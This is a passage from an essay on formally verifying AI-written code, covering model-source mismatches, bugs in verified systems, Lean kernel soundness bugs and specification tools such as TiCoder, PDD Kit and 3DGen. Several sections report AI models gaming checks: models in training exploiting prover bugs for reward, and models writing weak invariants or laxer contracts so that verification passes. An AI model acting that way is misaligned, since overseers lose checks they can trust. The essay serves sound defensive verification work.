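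A proof about a model may not hold for the source program if even one operator behaves differently in the two languages. Suppose a TypeScript program uses `i % 5` to wrap an index around a circular buffer of 5 slots, and the Lean model does the same. When i = −1, Lean's integer `%` gives 4 but TypeScript's gives −1. An agent can prove in Lean that the result is always between 0 and 4, while the real program looks up slot −1, which doesn't exist.

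Tolmach and Klaus describe several ways to connect a model to its source:

- **Mechanical translation.** A program translates the source by fixed rules, based on a formal definition of the language. People can prove the rules correct, as they did for the compiler CompCert, and correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. A language model offers no comparable guarantee.
- **Differential fuzzing.** A tool runs the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. This is cheap, but it has the blind spots of any sampling method.
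- **A refinement argument.** For a deliberately abstract model, such as one of a network protocol, someone shows that the model accounts for all the relevant behaviour of the real program. According to Tolmach and Klaus, automatic formalisation tends to skip this step.

yamafaktory's *Formal*, a tool that checks properties written by coding agents, uses a small version of the second method. Its example is also a function that wraps a position around a ring, and the author of the model lists five inputs on which the tool compares the model with the Python source. If the source were TypeScript code using `%`, the two inputs with a negative position would expose the mismatch and the other three wouldn't. The tool's documentation warns that nothing certifies that the model is faithful.

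A proof can also close the gap between a model and the code it represents. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a model of a blockchain's balance checks. Category later proved that the model is equivalent to the C++ function that performs the checks. Such a proof relies on a formal account of what C++ code does, so that account must also be trusted.

Unreviewed formal models can differ greatly from the code they describe. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models write formal models of real systems in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. Asked to model how the data store Etcd implements the Raft protocol, Claude returned more or less the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, accumulated received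 votes in a set, whereas in the real code a new vote overwrites the old one. Across leading language models, the specifications scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

### Where the bugs were in three verified systems

Even a proof about the actual code assumes things about the software around it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, written in Dafny, and in Verdi and Chapar, written in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). All three keep copies of data on several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs:

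| Where the bug was | Bugs | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Servers crashed, lost data or returned wrong results |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two of the bugs could let an incorrect program pass |
| Specification | 2 | An incorrect program could pass |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the search and specifically looked for protocol bugs. They found none in the verified systems, whereas their analysis of unverified distributed systems found many, even in mature ones. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

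The shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about ordinary services. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would always return a client's whole request, so it crashed when a read returned only part of one. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A third bug appeared in code generated from verified code. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function on another ran out of stack memory, because the proof didn't model stack limits.

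IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no shim-layer bugs. The specification bug described earlier let it pass verification even after the researchers changed seven lines to turn off duplicate detection. With detection off, a request that a client resent after a lost reply could be carried out twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew the specification didn't guarantee exactly-once handling and didn't consider it part of the property they had proved. They said the application running on top could remove duplicates, and they added a comment to the source code. Both positions were reasonable, which is a good reason to write down what a contract leaves out.

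The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. An assertion repeated the condition of the `if` statement around it, so it could never fail.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on the system code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in other parts of the trusted base. Still, the faulty interfaces were typically only a few hundred lines long, short enough for a team to test heavily. The researchers' own testing tools, which simulate events such as duplicated packets and interrupted disk writes, detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

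The Lean runtime bug mentioned earlier, which kirancodes.me reported after fuzzing lean-zip, fits this pattern. It was a buffer overflow in the C++ code that allocates memory for every Lean program. The runtime added 24 to n to reserve space for n bytes, so if n was close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The program then read far more data into the space than it could hold. Proving theorems about compression could not have revealed the bug, because every Lean proof about running code assumes a correct runtime.

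People can also disagree about which code a proof covers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) recounts that CE Labs replied that so far "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Users of these libraries need to know which functions "the verified code" includes.

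### Faults found in the verifiers

A soundness bug lets a verifier accept a proof of something false. Neither Dafny's verifier nor its compiler has been proved correct, and Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2026), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, note that earlier work found soundness bugs in both. They built proved-correct versions of the compiler and of the part of the verifier that generates verification conditions, for a subset of Dafny with loops, arrays and method calls. These proofs still rely on a model of the language. In Dafny, a new array contains arbitrary values, but the model fills it with default values to keep the definition simple.

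According to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), Lean's small kernel guards against faulty tactics, and soundness bugs in the kernel itself are rare. However, the surrounding software can still mislead people. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one tactic report success, without the usual warning, when the kernel had never checked a finished theorem.

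In the summer of 2026, people using AI found a series of faults in the kernel and the runtime beneath it:

| Lean release with the fix | Fault | Did another check help? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Hostile code could deceive a kernel running in the same process | Yes, comparator was unaffected |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped part of some type definitions | Comparator with Lean's kernel didn't; an up-to-date nanoda did |
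| 14 September | The answer to a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Yes, nanoda rejected the known exploits |
| 14 September | The kernel let through a term that it should have rejected | nanoda didn't; the checker lean4lean probably would have |
| 14 September | A counter in the runtime could overflow | Yes, any kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) credits Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with finding the last three using the company's internal models. It adds that all three need deliberately constructed input, so they matter to someone checking proofs from an untrusted source but not to a team that builds only its own code.

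The bug fixed on 28 July became public through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, which Ramana Kumar published with AI assistance on 25 July. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* excerpts an account by Leo de Moura, who explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs. The proof contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, in a place that Lean's kernel did not check. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report.

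De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. Independent checkers do help, because two of them will rarely make the same accidental mistake, but someone who can try many proofs can look for a false one that both accept. Keeping both programs up to date conflicts with the earlier advice to pin the verifier's version so that upgrades don't break proofs. A team can pin the version for daily work and run the final acceptance check on both that version and the latest patched release.

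Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a comment on the Collatz episode, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as well as in Lean.

### Can a prover withstand a hostile submission?

Interactive provers were developed among people who wanted their proofs to be right. A mathematician gains nothing by getting a flawed proof past Lean, but a model in training earns a reward whenever the check passes. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas bet $256 on how serious this problem will become. Max has worked in cybersecurity and formal methods, and Thomas writes and reviews code that extends Lean. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and experienced Lean programmers need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed.

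Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and Lean is one of the most attractive environments for training models. Lean also lets submitted files run arbitrary code, so a model has many places to look for weaknesses. Max says it is unclear whether OpenAI found the kernel bugs by searching for them or because a model had exploited them during training.

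Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and cheating, and disputes only that a false proof would survive inspection for long. Comparator reduces any submission, however elaborate, to a file of plain data that can't run code. Other kernels can check that file, and people can examine it with their own tools. For example, writing out the Collatz file's faulty definition as ordinary source code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about size, because a small exploit is much harder to find in 100 million lines of generated proof.

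All the known kernel exploits required someone to deliberately build an unusual object. An agent needs no exploit to pass with an empty list if the contract doesn't require the output to be a permutation of the input. For a team checking an agent's ordinary code, reviewing the protected contract and the list of axioms is therefore a higher priority than adding a second kernel. A laboratory that rewards a model millions of times for passing Lean has more reason to worry about the kernel, because training would reinforce any exploit the model stumbled on.

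## How people write specifications and check that they say what was meant

Verifiers, kernels and mutation tools can't check whether a specification matches what the person wanted. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri argues that only the user can judge this, so tools should help people turn informal requests into checkable statements, and should get as much information as possible from each question they ask the user. Better code generation alone won't solve the problem, because a model that misinterprets a request can still write code that looks right.

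### Two readings of "remove duplicates"

Lahiri's example is the earlier request to remove duplicates, which could mean turning [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4] or [1,3,4]. A language model typically answers with one line, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which gives the first result. If the user wanted the second, the code is wrong, but a reviewer who doesn't know which result the user wanted can't find the bug.

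With `xs` as the input and `ys` as the result, two assertions state the user's reading:

```python
assert all(xs.count(y) == 1 for y in ys)
assert all(x in ys for x in xs if xs.count(x) == 1)
```

The model's reading needs a different pair:

```python
assert set(ys) == set(xs)
assert len(ys) == len(set(ys))
```

These accept [1,2,3,4] and reject [1,3,4]. If the input is [3,1,2], both pairs accept [3,1,2], so that example wouldn't show which reading the user meant.

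Spec Kit, GitHub's set of steps for working with coding agents, includes a "Clarify" step to settle ambiguities and edge cases before planning begins (Microsoft, 2026). Lahiri objects that the result is still prose, so no machine can check the code against it.

### Questions about inputs on which programs disagree

TiCoder, a research tool, asks the user about specific inputs and outputs instead. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

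1. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each consisting of an input and an output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly, and asks whether the output is right.
4. It discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then asks about another test.

If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

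min(p, f) / max(p, f),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the candidates agree. Suppose that six of ten candidates for the duplicates task keep one copy of each number and four keep only the numbers that occur once. A test that [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4] scores 4/6, and either answer eliminates at least four candidates. A test that [3,1,2] gives [3,1,2] scores 0. The user can also reply that the input lies outside the task, as a negative number does for a square root. That answer supplies a precondition but eliminates no candidates.

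Fakhoury and colleagues tested this with 15 people and three short Python tasks. For each task, GPT-3.5 supplied four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to find the correct program, using a different version of the assistant for each task.

| What the assistant did first | Correct answers | Average time | Reported mental load (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it showed all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
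| Asked whether two tests were right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asked for the correct output of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the load participants reported. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but the study lists nine of the 15 as academics. Part of the gain may come from having less to read, because correct answers to the questions left only three or four programs to choose from.

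One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the claim that [1,2,4,6] gives 0 agreed with it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. A wrong answer like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so the researchers consider it essential that users can skip a question.

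Another TiCoder experiment used benchmark problems, with the reference solution supplying the answers in place of a user. On HumanEval, the share of problems for which GPT-4's first program was correct rose from 61% to 76% after one question. Adding a test to the prompt raised it only to 65%. The simulated user never makes a mistake, so real users would gain less.

TiCoder depends on differences in how the candidate programs behave. If all ten programs keep one copy of each number, every test scores 0, and nothing directs TiCoder to the other reading. Newer models write fewer faulty programs, but if their programs all follow the same interpretation, TiCoder will find fewer useful questions. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

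### An intent document that two people approve

PDD Kit applies the same idea to whole features. It runs inside Chopin, GitHub Next's shared planning tool, where it reads the existing code and asks the team the questions a careful reviewer would ask. It records the answers in an "intent artifact", a document that links the team's own words to the formal specification. Two reviewers have to approve the plan.

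After the Verus proof and the tests, the kit marks each result as proved or tested. The tests cover parts such as a third-party cryptography library. A language model also looks for gaps, which go back to the coding agent. If the specification contradicts itself, the team must decide which requirement to change.

GitHub Next designed this process to avoid what it calls "vibe verification". When a model writes its own formal specification, or its developers have tuned it to produce proofs, it tends to choose weak invariants, which pass the verifier but rule out almost nothing. GitHub Next considers a passed check on the wrong specification worse than no check, because it looks like assurance. The training experiments described earlier, in which models rewarded for verification wrote contracts that required less, support this warning.

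Human approval helps only if the reviewers notice what the document leaves out. One of GitHub Next's sample requirements is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." Translated literally, it means that if the login function issues an admin token, the account is an admin account. A function that refuses every login satisfies this. The team presumably also wants an administrator with the right password to get a token, but someone has to think of that separate requirement.

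The only published evidence so far is one demonstration. Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), a French summary of a Microsoft Research post, reports that the team tried the kit on the login code of Pet Store, a shop written in Rust. Verus exposed existing bugs, and the developer reviewed only the intent, without reading the generated code line by line. A single trial by the tool's makers doesn't show how often reviewers would miss a gap like the one in the token example.

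### Using another program as the specification

People who don't read logical formulas can often express what they want as a program. De Moura recommends using a simple, obviously correct program as the specification. A user who writes one with an AI can also run it. For example, running a duplicate-removal program on [1,2,3,2,4] shows which kind of removal it performs.

The simple version that code is compared against can be a mathematical object instead of a program. *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) specifies a bitset, which stores a set of small numbers as individual bits, by requiring it to behave like an ordinary set. For numbers from 0 to 127, the code uses two 64-bit integers, and it adds the number 70 by switching on bit 6 of the second one. The specification only has to require the new set to equal the old one with 70 added, so a reader can check it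 without knowing how the bits are arranged. Crichton wrote most of the specifications by hand and relied heavily on AI for the proofs.

An existing program is especially useful when the task is to change it. Lahiri notes that most development modifies existing code, so the user's intent includes much of what the code already does. If the request is to handle empty input, for example, the specification can be

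new(x) = old(x) for every x other than [],

plus the desired result for []. If the request is to add caching, all the results should stay the same. Alcides Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that an agent from the AI company Harmonic fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Comparing the two versions on random inputs, as described earlier, is cheaper.

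Either way, the new program inherits any mistakes in the old one that nobody has listed as exceptions.

### From an internet standard to a verified parser

Sometimes people have already agreed on what they want, but only in prose. RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols, describe the format of each message in text and diagrams. Programmers turn these descriptions into parsers, which read incoming data and reject malformed messages. Mistakes in parsers are a leading source of security holes.

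*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) uses agents running GPT-4 to translate RFCs into 3D, a small language for describing data formats. EverParse then turns the description into C code, with a proof that the code accepts exactly the messages described. People therefore have to check the description but not the C code.

The proof doesn't cover the translation from the RFC into 3D. For instance, TCP sends the high byte of a number first, so a 16-bit number has to be declared as `UINT16BE` in 3D. If someone writes `UINT16` instead, the parser reads a maximum segment size of 1,460 as 46,085, and EverParse still proves that the code matches the 3D description.

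To catch such mistakes, 3DGen converts each description into a formula and uses the solver Z3 to find packets that the description accepts and packets that it rejects. It then checks whether Wireshark, a widely used network analyser, classifies them the same way. The agents made five attempts at each of 20 formats, and for nine formats at least one description matched Wireshark on every test. For the other 11, the researchers found that the agents had followed the RFC and Wireshark hadn't, usually because Wireshark accepted packets that the RFC forbids. After two of the researchers corrected Wireshark's labels by hand, 3DGen had a passing description for all 20 formats. If they had treated Wireshark as the specification, they would have rejected correct descriptions of more than half the formats.

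Z3 can also compare two descriptions by finding a packet that only one of them accepts or proving that no such packet exists. Eight formats had more than one description that passed, and for seven of these, some of the descriptions differed in meaning. For example, only one of two IPv4 descriptions limited a flags field to the values that the RFC allows. As with TiCoder, a person can settle such a difference by looking at one example, but Z3 can also prove that no differences remain.

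EverParse's developers had written descriptions for seven of the formats. Two of the generated descriptions were equivalent to theirs, two lacked constraints, and in the remaining three cases the developers had made the mistake. Their original description of UDP, one of the simplest protocols, omitted a constraint on the length field. The corrected description is eight lines long.

### Who should write the specification

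A model can make the same mistake in a specification as in the code, just as it can with a property-based test. *The Verification Bottleneck in AI-Generated Software* (2026) gives the example of a feature that sends users a reset link. Writing a specification before the code raised the question of whether the link should work only once, which the original request hadn't mentioned. An agent testing its own feature would have checked that the link worked, and the test would have passed.

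De Moura also wants the verifier to be independent of the company that supplies the AI. An independent verifier can catch a bad proof, but it will still accept a correct proof of a specification that allows the reset link to work twice.

StrongDM, which makes access-management software, has taken the division of labour further than most companies. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, the company's AI team announced in February 2026 that people write the specifications and choose the test scenarios, while agents write, test and release the code. Nobody reviews the code, so if a requirement is missing from both the specifications and the scenarios, only an agent or a customer can catch it.

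The evidence that separation helps is mostly indirect. In the 3DGen study, comparing the generated descriptions with the handwritten ones exposed errors in both. In the CLEVER audit, agents working from the same English descriptions as the human authors found faults in half of the reference specifications. Both results support having a second author, though not necessarily a human one. A second copy of the same model may be less useful because it could misread the request in the same way. Neither study compared agents that wrote their own specifications with agents that received them from someone else, so they don't show how much separation improves the finished code.

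### Whether specifications are easier to read and write than code

Lahiri expects specifications to become the main link between people and code that they may never read. De Moura says that writing a specification isn't always easy, but that it is easier than writing an optimised program, and that AI can explain a formal specification in plain language. A specification can also be much shorter than the code. The 3DGen description of UDP takes 7 lines, compared with 158 lines of generated C, and the one for TCP takes 45, compared with 615.

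Livshits, in *The Specification Spectrum*, argues that for messy real-world applications a complete formal specification can often be longer and harder to write than the program, which he calls "specification inversion". A programmer who writes code by hand works out what it should do along the way, whereas someone who writes only the specification has to do all of that thinking in advance. A second objection is that a verified component still has to work with databases, caches and libraries that nobody has verified.

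Fakhoury and colleagues cite an earlier Microsoft project that took 18 months of "careful specification engineering and discovery" to describe its network formats in about 5,000 lines of 3D. Dubray (2026) argues in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* that formal verification is rare in production software because the models have historically taken more work to write and maintain than they were worth.

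Whether a specification is shorter than the program depends on the task. Two clauses are enough to specify sorting, however complicated the algorithm. But if a shop has 40 discount rules with no common pattern, the code and the specification each have to state all 40, so the specification may be no shorter.

A short specification can still be hard to judge. Expert reviewers approved the common-elements contract even though it accepted an empty list, and EverParse's developers overlooked the missing constraint in a description of about eight lines. Livshits's article illustrates property-based testing with a sorting test that requires only ascending order. In *From Intent to Proof*, a forum discussion about using Dafny for web applications, one participant calls specifications much easier to inspect than code. Another replies that subtle mistakes in complex specifications can easily make them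 impossible to satisfy. A trial would provide better evidence than these examples if some reviewers read the code and others read the specification, with the same misunderstanding planted in both.

The effort is easier to justify if the specification doesn't have to be complete. Lahiri describes a range of options, from a few examples to languages like 3D in which the specification determines the program, with run-time assertions and proved contracts in between. A team can start with examples where a request is most ambiguous and add more where reliability matters most. It can later use the examples to test a postcondition, and the postcondition to guide the search for invariants.

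*A complete production webapp in Lean* gives an example of this in ordinary software. Its developer proved that an agent can't change anything unless its access token has write permission, that the pages are well-formed HTML, and that the chat messages read from the database are the ones that were saved. These proofs don't require a full description of what the application should do. As with the no-crash proofs, the useful features still need their own tests or theorems.

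Livshits also favours a mixture of types, property-based tests and proofs for selected parts, so the practical disagreement with Lahiri and de Moura is limited mainly to how much ordinary software will ever justify a full specification. For a team that can write only a few clauses, deciding which to write first is a more pressing problem. Lahiri suggests ranking clauses by how many bugs each would prevent, but lists finding a scalable way to do this among the field's open problems.
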